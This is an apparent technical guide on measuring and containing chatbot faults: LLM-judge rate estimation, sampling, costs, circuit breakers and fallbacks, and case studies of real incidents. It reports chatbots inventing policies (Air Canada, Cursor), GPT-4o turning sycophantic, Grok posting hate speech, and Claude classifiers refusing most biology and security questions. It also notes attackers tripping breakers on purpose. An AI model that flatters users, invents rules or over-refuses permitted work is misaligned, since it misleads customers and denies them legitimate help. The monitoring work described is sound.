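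In 10,000 simulated evaluations, each with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the paper's interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw scores almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the paper's intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

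### When human labels alone are better

An operator could also skip the judge and count the bad replies among the human-labelled ones. On Chatbot Arena, this gave a more precise estimate than the corrected verdicts of any of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tried. On an easier benchmark, a judge did better than human labels alone.

By that criterion, the worked example's judge is worth calibrating only if between about 8% and 50% of replies are bad, but only 0.05% of the delivered replies are bad. To estimate that rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label roughly 7,700 random replies. The Rogan–Gladen correction would need about 650,000 labelled good replies for the same precision, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of replies.

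*Prediction-powered inference* uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the bad rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts on a much larger one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But a judge adds little when bad replies are rare. A variance formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) implies that the worked example's judge could reduce the variance of the human estimate by at most 28% if 2% of replies were bad, and by about 1% at the actual 0.05%.

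Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the share of bad replies differs between the calibration set and live traffic, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. The shares will differ here because 600 random delivered replies would contain, on average, 0.3 bad ones, so the shop has to collect bad replies on purpose to measure sensitivity. Those replies should still resemble the bad ones in live traffic, because a judge may spot the faults customers complain about more easily than the faults customers don't notice.

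Shen and colleagues propose a method for small calibration sets that estimates the bad rate and the judge's error rates together, using the labels to keep the error rates within a plausible range. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that treats easy and difficult cases separately reduced it by up to about 30%. If the range is wrong, the method introduces a small bias. When bad replies are rare, a wrong range for the false-flag rate causes far more bias than a wrong range for sensitivity, about 49 times as much at a bad rate of 2%.

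Sometimes an operator only wants to know whether the bad rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flag rate, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty. For the shop's judge, a limit of 1% bad replies becomes a flag rate of 2.68%. With 4,950 judged replies and a calibration set of 5,000 good and 100 bad ones, the shop could claim to be under the limit only if the judge flagged less than about 2.2% of the judged replies. With only 500 good replies in the calibration set, the threshold would fall to 1.6%. Even a flawless chatbot would nearly always fail that test, because the judge wrongly flags 2% of good replies.

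In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the test kept the risk of approving a bad system near the intended 5%. With a good judge, it also approved acceptable systems more often than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered methods usually did even better. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures, which the shop wants to measure.

A cheaper option is for the shop to have people check every flag. Once they have removed the false ones, the specificity is effectively 100%, and the true rate is the confirmed flag rate divided by the sensitivity. In 30 days, reviewers would check about 3,000 flags and confirm about 52. If the sensitivity is 70%, the estimate is 50 bad replies a day, plus or minus 14. Reviewers reading replies at random would have to read about 104,000 to find 52 bad ones.

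### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a negative rate whenever the flag rate is below the judge's false-flag rate. For the shop, this would happen on more than four days in ten, because its expected flag rate of 2.03% is barely above the judge's false-flag rate of 2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a language model to decide whether two review comments make the same point, sets negative results to zero, but the true rate may still be above zero.

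A small calibration set can have the same effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to the share of recommended items that don't exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

For a check that never flags anything, like the release gate at Lumivate, the corrected rate is zero or negative however many bad replies there are. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a similar gate flagged 10% of conversations and caught about a fifth of the bad ones, the true rate of bad conversations could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. They call this illustrative because they assumed the specificity and took the sensitivity from counts of recurring problems, not single conversations. The shop's judge should produce about 99 false flags a day, so a day with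 no flags would mean that the judge or its data feed had stopped working.

The correction can also mislead when the judge is less accurate for one group of users. Suppose 2% of English replies and 2% of Spanish replies are bad, but the judge's specificity is 98% in English and 96% in Spanish. It flags 5.32% of the Spanish replies. If the operator corrects this figure using the English specificity, the estimated bad rate for Spanish is 4.9%, more than twice the true rate.

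Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing two chatbot models instead of two groups of users. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at recognizing Gemma's errors than Qwen's.

| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
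|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibration sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong answer worse, and its interval suggested high confidence. Only the prediction-powered method found the right winner, though it exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and making weaker claims when that accuracy is low or differs between models. The same advice applies to operators who compare languages or customer groups.

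The people who label a calibration set should not see the judge's verdict before they label it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the verdict, which may have drawn the labels toward the judge's answer and made the judge seem more accurate.

### Choosing the sample

The simplest design is to sample replies at random. Every reply has the same chance of selection, so the estimation methods above apply directly. But the judge may not see the earlier messages it needs, and on average only 2.5 of the shop's 4,950 sampled replies are bad.

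Sampling whole conversations lets the judge find faults that only show across several messages. But bad replies often cluster in the same conversation, because a chatbot that gives the wrong returns period once may repeat it. If the 50 bad replies come from 17 conversations, and the judge flags 70% of the bad conversations it reads, a 5% sample has a 45% chance of catching at least one, compared with 83% if each bad reply were in a separate conversation. Replies from the same conversation also add less information than independent ones, so an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* dealt with a similar problem, several comments on the same scientific paper, by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole papers and keeping each paper's comments together when calculating its intervals. The shop can do the same with conversations.

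Oversampling risky traffic finds more bad replies with the same sample size. Suppose 10% of delivered replies concern refunds or returns, and these contain 35 of the 50 bad ones. The shop still samples 4,950 replies but takes half of them from this group. To estimate the overall bad rate, it must weight each sampled reply by the number of replies it represents, about 4 in the risky group and 36 in the rest.

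| | Random sample | Half from risky traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies in the sample | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Chance of catching a given bad reply about refunds or returns | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Chance of catching any other given bad reply | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Standard error of the estimated 50 bad replies, with a perfect judge | 31 | 25 |

Oversampling nearly quadruples the number of bad replies in the sample but makes the estimate only slightly more precise. Each bad reply sampled from the ordinary traffic counts as 36 bad replies in the estimate, so the result depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include one.

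Pinterest selects posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. At the same labelling budget, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as selection by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score. They also give posts without a score a chance of selection, so that the sample doesn't miss new kinds of violation.

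Weighting corrects for unequal selection but doesn't correct for the judge's mistakes. The judge may make more mistakes on risky content, so Pinterest draws the posts for human checking by the same method as the main sample. As a rule of thumb, its engineers apply the Rogan–Gladen correction only once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The shop's false-flag rate is nearly equal to its measured rate.

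To measure what the guardrail misses, the operator has to sample replies that the guardrail passed, because blocked drafts only show how many blocks were wrong. The shop needs both samples to calculate the miss rate. The 450 correct blocks are easy to estimate because almost half of the blocked drafts are bad, but the 50 misses are harder to estimate. The operator should also measure the judge's sensitivity on bad replies that passed the guardrail, because these may be harder to recognize than the bad drafts it blocked.

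### What judging costs

The daily token cost of judging is:

**s × replies × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

Pinterest's instructions take about 3,000 tokens, and the model writes at most 100. Suppose the shop's judge uses the same amounts plus 1,000 tokens of conversation, and its model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Each verdict then costs $0.0045. The shop may pay less if it caches the instructions or accepts slower batch processing.

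Checking the flags costs more. If a person needs two minutes per flag and costs $30 an hour, each flag costs $1 to check. The judge flags about 2% of replies, so checking adds about $0.02 per judged reply.

| Share judged | Tokens per day | Checking flags per day | Bad replies caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 | $20 | 0.35 |
| 5% | $22 | $101 | 1.75 |
| 20% | $89 | $403 | 7 |
| 100% | $446 | $2,015 | 35 |

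Cost and catches both grow in proportion to the share judged, *s*, so each caught reply costs about $70 at any *s*. Judging everything is worth it if catching one bad reply saves more than $70. This is unlikely for a wrong returns period on a kettle, but plausible for a wrong medicine dose if staff can reach the patient in time. It can also make sense for a chatbot with only 1,000 replies a day, where judging everything costs about $25 including the checks. For estimating the bad rate, judging 100% instead of 5% costs 20 times as much but narrows the sampling part of the interval only by a factor of about 4.5, and it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the calibration set.

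## How a circuit breaker stops or reduces the service

When a faulty update gives wrong answers to hundreds of customers, a circuit breaker can act on the whole service. It can do this by counting failed calls, as in the original software pattern, or bad replies.

### Closed, open and half-open

In *Failure Comes in Flavors*, slides for a 2008 talk, Michael Nygard explains the circuit breaker by observing that faults cluster. If a remote program fails to answer, it will probably keep failing for minutes or hours. Retrying immediately makes users wait longer and puts more load on a system that is already failing, so a breaker waits before it tries again.

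Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* sets out the algorithm as three states. The names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that traffic flows.

| State | What happens to a request | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes to the model, and the breaker counts failures within a time window | The count passes the threshold, and the breaker opens |
| Open | It gets an error or the fallback at once, without reaching the model | The waiting time runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
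| Half-open | A few trial requests go to the model | If all succeed, the breaker closes. If one fails, it opens again and the wait restarts |

The shop's chatbot handles about 69 requests a minute. Suppose its breaker opens after 20 failures within a minute, waits 30 seconds and then sends five trial requests. If the model's provider stops answering and each call times out after ten seconds, the breaker opens about 27 seconds into the outage. From then on, customers get the fallback without a ten-second wait.

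Operators can vary these settings. In the simplest version in Martin Fowler's article *Circuit Breaker*, each successful call resets the failure count, so only consecutive failures trip the breaker. Fowler also suggests tripping on a failure rate, such as 50%, or using different limits for different errors. Microsoft adds that a breaker can wait longer if the fault persists, and can trip on a single response if it contains enough information. Both recommend letting staff trip and reset the breaker by hand.

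### Wrong answers that count as successes

A web service returns a status code for each call, and 200 means success. The wrong reply that promises 60 days arrives on time with code 200, so the breaker counts it as a success. In the simplest type of breaker, it also resets the failure count.

A refusal by a safety classifier also arrives with code 200, according to *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates never detects these refusals, and advises developers to record them as a separate signal.

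To react to content, a breaker needs a program that turns a judge's verdicts into something it can count. LiteLLM makes a gateway, which is software that passes an application's requests to different models. LiteLLM's *LLM as a judge* describes a setting in which a judge scores each reply and the gateway rejects low-scoring ones with error code 422. An ordinary breaker can count these errors if its operator adds that code to the ones it counts. But the gateway holds each reply until the judge has finished, so the judge acts as a guardrail and adds the same kind of delay. In another setting, the gateway delivers the reply and only logs the verdict, so a separate program would have to count the failures.

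Several developers recommend breakers that react to quality. tianpan.co's *Treating your LLM provider as an unreliable upstream* (2026) proposes checking a sample of replies and switching to another provider when the quality score drops, even if the first is technically healthy. Amte, in *Circuit Breaker for LLMs*, describes a breaker that monitors failure rate, latency and quality. An article on the developer site DZone presents a LaunchDarkly product that can continue, pause or reverse the rollout of a new model version based on a judge's score.

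This is advice and a product description, and there is little public evidence on how such breakers perform. An operator would want to know how long they take to detect a real fault and how often they trip without one. The worked example can give estimates, but they depend on its assumptions.

### What can trip a breaker on content

Suppose an update raises the share of delivered replies that are bad from the usual 0.05% to 2%, so customers receive about 82 bad replies an hour. The shop could connect its breaker to any of five triggers.

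| Trigger | Delay | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in guardrail blocks | Minutes | A stricter guardrail, an attack, or harmless questions about something new |
| Rise in judged failures | Hours with a 5% sample | Chance, or a change in the judge |
| One severe confirmed case | Minutes after someone finds it, which may take days | Few, but the case may be isolated |
| User complaints | Hours to weeks | Correct answers that customers dislike |
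| Human decision | Depends on who is watching and who may act | Misreading a dashboard or an isolated complaint |

Guardrail blocks give the fastest signal because the guardrail checks every draft. The shop's guardrail normally blocks about 40 drafts an hour. If 2% of delivered replies are bad while the guardrail still catches 90% of bad drafts, then about 17% of drafts must be bad, and blocks rise to about 650 an hour. A breaker that trips at 100 blocks in the last hour would trip in about six minutes, after about seven bad replies had reached customers.

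But if the guardrail cannot detect the fault, for example because the help article is wrong, the number of blocks does not rise. The shop then needs a person, a complaint or a judge model that has the correct policy to find the fault.

A single severe case can justify a stop without any statistics. If the chatbot reveals one customer's address to another, the shop should not wait for a second case before switching off its access to customer records. The delay comes mostly from finding the case, because a judge model that checks 5% of replies with 70% sensitivity has only a 3.5% chance of catching a single bad reply.

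Complaints can reveal faults that both the guardrail and the judge miss, but the kettle customer may not complain until the shop refuses her return a week later. The operator can shorten the delay with a "report this answer" button. Staff should check the reports before letting them trip a breaker, because some customers will report a correct refusal.

A person can combine weak signals, such as two odd complaints on the day of an update. This works at night only if someone on duty has access to the switch and permission to use it without a meeting.

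### How long a sampled judge takes

Now suppose the guardrail misses the fault but the judge detects it with its usual 70% sensitivity. About 24,800 replies go out in six hours, and the judge scores about 1,240 of them. It normally flags 2.03% of those, or about 25. When 2% of replies are bad, it flags 3.36%, or about 42. The normal count has a standard deviation of about 5, so this is a rise of about 3.3 standard deviations. In those six hours, about 495 bad replies reach customers.

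Even then, the breaker would trip only slightly more than half the time, because the expected 42 flags barely exceed its limit of 41, which is roughly three standard deviations above normal. The calculation also assumes that the judge scores replies as they go out. If the shop runs the judge overnight to save money, the delay could grow by most of a day.

If the judge scores every reply, it flags about 139 in the first hour instead of the normal 84, a rise of about six standard deviations. About 82 bad replies go out in that hour. Judge tokens cost $446 a day instead of $22 at the prices assumed earlier. The breaker uses only the count, so nobody has to check all the extra flags.

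The shop could instead keep the 5% sample and have people check each flag immediately. They would confirm an average of 0.4 bad replies in six normal hours and about 17 in six hours of the fault. A breaker that trips at four confirmed cases within six hours would take an average of about an hour and 25 minutes to trip during the fault, plus checking time, while about 115 bad replies go out. Normal traffic would trip it about once every two months, assuming that bad replies occur independently. Checking would cost about $100 a day, but the shop would need somebody available around the clock.

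Checking flags by hand also helps distinguish a change in the judge from a real fault. If the judge's specificity dropped from 98% to 97%, its flag rate would rise to 3.03%, which is hard to tell from the 3.36% that the real fault produces. A person who reads ten of the new flags will usually notice the difference.

### Repeated looks and cumulative sums

A limit that rarely gives a false alarm in a single check does so much more often when software applies it continuously. During a normal six-hour period, the judge's count reaches 41 by chance about 0.2% of the time. A breaker that checks four separate periods a day therefore gives a false alarm about once every four months. If it instead recounts the last six hours after every judged reply, it has many more chances to catch a random peak and gives a false alarm about every two and a half weeks.

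If the circuit breaker counts flags in separate periods, a fault that begins in the middle of one period may not show until the end of the next. A shorter window reveals a large fault sooner but contains too few flags to reveal a small one.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids the choice of window. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting goods in production. It keeps a running total that grows when flags are more frequent than expected and shrinks when they are not. For the shop's judge, the rule could be:

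**new total = old total + new flags − 0.0264 × newly judged replies, or zero if this is negative**

The number 0.0264 lies between the normal flag rate of 0.0203 and the faulty rate of 0.0336. In a normal hour, the judge scores about 206 replies and flags about 4.2, while the rule subtracts about 5.5, so the total stays near zero. During the fault, the judge flags about 6.9 an hour and the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, weeks of normal traffic would build up a large negative total, which the flags from a new fault would first have to cancel.

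If the breaker trips at a total of 12, normal traffic causes a false alarm about once every five weeks, and the breaker detects the 2% fault after six to seven hours on average. It is no faster than the six-hour count because both use the same few flags. But its false-alarm rate already accounts for checking the total after every reply, and the same rule trips in about half an hour if 20% of replies are bad. If the judge scores every reply, the shop has to raise the limit to about 18 to keep false alarms equally rare, and the breaker then detects the 2% fault in about half an hour.

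### What an open breaker can do

Stopping the service completely is the safest response to a fault nobody understands, but the most disruptive. When 2% of replies are bad, a full stop withholds 49 good replies for every bad one. An open breaker can usually leave customers with a reduced service instead.

| What the breaker does | What customers still get | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the previous model or instructions | Nearly everything | The fault lies in a help article or tool that both versions use |
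| Switches to a weaker model | Answers to simpler questions | As above, and the weaker model may add mistakes of its own |
| Sends fixed text, such as a link to the returns policy | General information | The customer's question depends on her own order |
| Switches tools off | Answers, but no refunds or cancellations | The answers themselves are wrong |
| Passes chats to human agents | Everything, after a wait | Too few agents are available |

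The breaker can also cut off only part of the service. Nygard describes its purpose as severing malfunctioning features. He also recommends dividing a system into compartments, which he calls bulkheads after the walls inside a ship, so that one part can fail without causing the rest to fail.

If the whole rise in bad replies comes from questions about refunds and returns, which make up 10% of traffic, about 20% of the replies to those questions are bad. Stopping only that function withholds four good replies for every bad one, compared with 49 if the whole service stops. Counting flagged replies separately for that function also detects the fault sooner. In two hours, the judge scores about 41 of its replies and flags about six, up from the usual one. However, a shop with ten separate breakers has ten sources of false alarms.

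A breaker that applies to a single user is useful for handling abuse. If one account keeps trying to extract other customers' data, the shop can restrict that account without affecting the others.

Some requests can wait until the service recovers. Fowler gives the example of queuing a credit card authorization, and the shop could queue refunds too. Nygard points out that this may require changing business rules, because someone has to decide, for example, whether a return requested on day 30 still counts if the system processes it on day 31.

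### Claude's fallback

Anthropic's 2026 Claude models also switch to a weaker model, but classifiers control the switch. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation* (using a model's output to train a competing one). If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

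Anthropic has since changed the routing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* give the following rules for its own apps. "Dual-use" means work with both helpful and harmful applications.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Some work on building advanced language models |
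|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model answers |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |

Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, without a fallback. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cybersecurity check on Opus 5 starts with a probe that reads the model's activations on every request. The probe passes anything it flags to a second model that judges the input and output, much like Cunningham and colleagues' cascade. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback.

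The fallback appears to limit what users can do with the stronger model. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers route those tasks to Opus 4.8.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure comes from the company's own early data, and each session may contain many requests. The rate depends heavily on the subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from two testing companies. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

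Many of these fallbacks were false alarms that Anthropic had accepted in advance. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool than with Fable 5. Calculating a new overall rate from these reductions would require knowing how much each subject contributed to the original 5%.

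A provider can lose customers because of false alarms. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Claude's fallback is a guardrail that redirects single requests rather than a circuit breaker. One flagged request triggers it, no matter how many others were flagged that day, and other users keep the stronger model. An ordinary breaker would count rate limits, overloads and server errors on the chosen model, but Anthropic's developer documentation states that these do not trigger the fallback.

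After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, which resembles a small circuit breaker and avoids a wasted attempt each time. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. API developers have to set up the fallback themselves, and could add a real breaker by counting refusals across all conversations.

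### Starting again

An ordinary breaker restarts the service on a timer because overloads and network faults often clear by themselves. But a wrong help article stays wrong until someone corrects it, so a breaker that opened because of bad content should stay open until staff have found the cause, or at least removed the change that preceded the fault.

Five successful trial requests are also too few. If 2% of replies are still bad, five in a row will be good about 90% of the time. A judge that scores 5% of traffic would probably score none of the five. During a restart, the judge should score every trial reply, and people should check the ones it flags.

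For the shop, 300 trial replies would be a reasonable start. If the fault is still there, about six replies are bad, and people checking the judge's flags confirm about four of them. The chance that they confirm none is about 1.5%. If the fault is gone, they confirm none about 90% of the time. They also have to dismiss about six false flags, so checking takes around 20 minutes. At 10% of normal traffic, the trial lasts about 43 minutes.

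The first trial can also run in shadow mode, where the repaired chatbot drafts replies to live messages but customers still get the fallback, so no one receives a bad draft. Shadow mode cannot test a whole conversation, because the customer responds to the fallback's answer, not the draft. It also cannot safely test real refunds. The shop still needs a trial with a small share of customers before it raises traffic in steps.

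A breaker's old limits may no longer suit the service after a repair. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in response to US export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) then announced a restart with a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. A breaker that still used the earlier block rate as its baseline could trip again without any new fault. The operator should measure the new normal block rate during the trial and reset the cumulative total to zero.

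### How breakers fail

Low traffic makes statistical triggers slow. A chatbot with 1,000 replies a day and a 5% sample takes about 25 days to collect the 1,240 verdicts that the shop gets in six hours. If the judge scores every reply, collecting them takes 30 hours, during which about 25 bad replies go out. For a service this small, checking every flag and acting on the first few confirmed cases works better. A breaker that trips on a percentage also needs a minimum number of requests, or one failure out of two requests at night will count as a 50% failure rate.

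Portkey's *Retries, fallbacks, and circuit breakers in LLM apps* warns that a fallback behind the same provider or on the same infrastructure can fail in the same way. A fallback can also repeat a content error, often because it relies on the same document. If the returns article wrongly gives 60 days, the older model will repeat it, and so may a human agent who looks it up. Fixed text that somebody checked separately avoids this, provided the shop updates it when the policy changes.

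A fallback model also needs its own guardrails. Anthropic's Opus models have safety systems that may block a request a second time, but an operator who connects a fallback model in a hurry may forget the output check. Anthropic advises developers to configure the fallback on every request path, including retries and background jobs. A breaker moves all traffic at once, so the fallback model and its guardrails need enough capacity for the full load.

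Human agents have the same problem. If conversations average six chatbot replies, the shop has about 690 conversations an hour. An agent who handles one at a time, at ten minutes each, can finish six an hour, so replacing the chatbot would take about 115 agents. If the shop passed only refunds and returns to agents, it would need about 12. It can also give fixed answers to simple questions and let customers leave a message, so that agents have time for urgent cases.

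Attackers may trip a breaker on purpose. If the limit is 100 guardrail blocks an hour and a normal hour has about 40, an attacker who gets one more draft blocked every minute could shut the chatbot down. Some attackers may want to reach the fallback, if its guardrail is weaker or its human agents are easier to deceive. To defend against this, the shop can count each account only once, restrict suspicious accounts separately, and let the block count trigger only a mild response, such as switching off refunds. The shop could then require a person to read some of the blocked drafts before stopping the whole service, although this delays the shutdown by a few minutes when the fault is real.

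## What stopped real chatbots, and how the fault was noticed

In the public accounts of chatbot failures, people decided to stop or change the service, usually after users complained. None of these accounts describes an automatic circuit breaker that tripped on bad content. Most of the detail comes from the companies that ran the systems.

### Invented policies at Air Canada and Cursor

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy tickets at full price and claim a bereavement refund afterwards. According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), an article by the information-systems professor Uri Gal, the airline had no such policy and refused to honor the advice. Moffatt sued, and in February 2024 a tribunal ruled in his favor, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible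 for its own actions. The shop in the kettle example may likewise have to keep a mistaken promise of 60 days, so a wrong reply that its checks miss could cost it money as well as an apology.

In April 2025, the code editor Cursor began logging some customers out when they switched between computers. Customers who asked why got an email from "Sam", who called this expected behavior under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was an AI bot and that the policy did not exist. A user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and others began to cancel their subscriptions. The company corrected the claim three hours after the Reddit thread, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*.

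Cursor seems to have kept the bot running. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes co-founder Michael Truell, who said that the company still used AI for first replies to support emails but now labelled them. Cursor also refunded the customer who had raised the issue and fixed the software fault that had caused the logouts on slow connections.

An output guardrail that compares drafts with the company's documents would have had a fair chance of catching this reply, because no document contained the policy. The bot may also have delayed the fix for the login fault. Companies learn about faults partly from support emails, and the bot told people who reported this one that it was intended behavior.

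### An old script at Woolworths

In February 2026, customers of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, reported that its assistant Olive had started talking about its mother. The AI Incident Database dates the first reports to mid-February, with one example from February 12. eNCA's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* reports that Woolworths told the news agency AFP an employee had written the lines several years earlier to make Olive more personal. The company removed the script after the complaints, by March 3, and left the rest of Olive in service.

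Gal thinks anything resembling a birth date triggered a stored "fun fact" from the old script. If so, a guardrail that checked only the language model's replies would have missed these facts. A monitor for sudden changes would also have missed them if they had been appearing at a steady rate for years.

In further testing, Olive also gave wrong prices for basic items. Gal suspects that a weak connection to the live price database was the cause, though the University of Sydney article doesn't say whether Woolworths confirmed this. The wrong prices are the more worrying fault for a shop, because customers are less likely to notice them than an assistant mentioning its mother.

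### Two chatbots switched off after an update

In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD could not get its chatbot to help find a missing parcel. He asked it to write a poem criticizing the company and then to swear, and it did both. HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* reproduces his post about the exchange, dated January 18. DPD had used AI in the chat for years. It blamed a system update from the day before its statement and said it had immediately disabled the AI element, according to Fortune (2024).

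A list of swear words would have blocked one of these replies. Blocking the poem would have required a written rule against insulting the company and a model able to apply it.

The second chatbot, xAI's Grok, replies to users publicly on the social network X. On July 7, 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, an update restored a set of discarded instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic comments. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI says it noticed the replies that morning, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), so at least roughly three hours passed before it stopped them.

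Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that Grok's account thanked X users for helping the company find the problem quickly. Thousands of people can see a bad post on X, while usually only one person reads a bad reply in a support chat. The account also said xAI had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which implies that Grok had no effective output guardrail against hate speech when the update went live.

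To find the cause, xAI tested the instructions piece by piece and identified several lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. It then removed the old code and published the new instructions.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked in testing

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several checks that were in place: automated tests, safety tests that could block a launch, trial use by in-house experts, and an A/B test. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version, and the company compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

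The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, so the company released it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the update had also added to the signals that rewarded the model in training. The test therefore partly measured what the model had been trained to increase. A circuit breaker that counted thumbs-down votes might not have tripped either, because people often approve of a reply that agrees with them.

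| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded that the model was misbehaving |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect |
| Monday, April 28 | Began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

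Some users had the faulty version for up to five days, though it was milder after Sunday night. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI says it discovered the fault through both user feedback and internal signals, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) emphasizes widespread user reports.

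Changing the instructions was faster than returning to the older model, because OpenAI had to move traffic back gradually to keep the service stable. An operator whose circuit breaker switches to an older model should measure how long the switch takes under full load, since users keep getting bad replies until it is complete.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and decided that problems such as hallucination and deception can block a launch. It had previously used tests for these problems mainly to track progress. As with the judge's notes at Lumivate, a bad result did not necessarily stop anything.

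### Three faults in Claude's servers

A fault that affects only some requests is harder to notice than one that affects all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The faults overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | What it affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on August 31 | Fix began September 4 and reached all of Anthropic's own platform by September 16 |
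| A wrong setting corrupted the output | August 25 | Three models, with Thai or Chinese characters in some English replies | September 2 |
| A software error sometimes discarded the most likely next token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The misrouting grew worse on August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more short requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many requests. The misrouting affected some users much more than others because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too.

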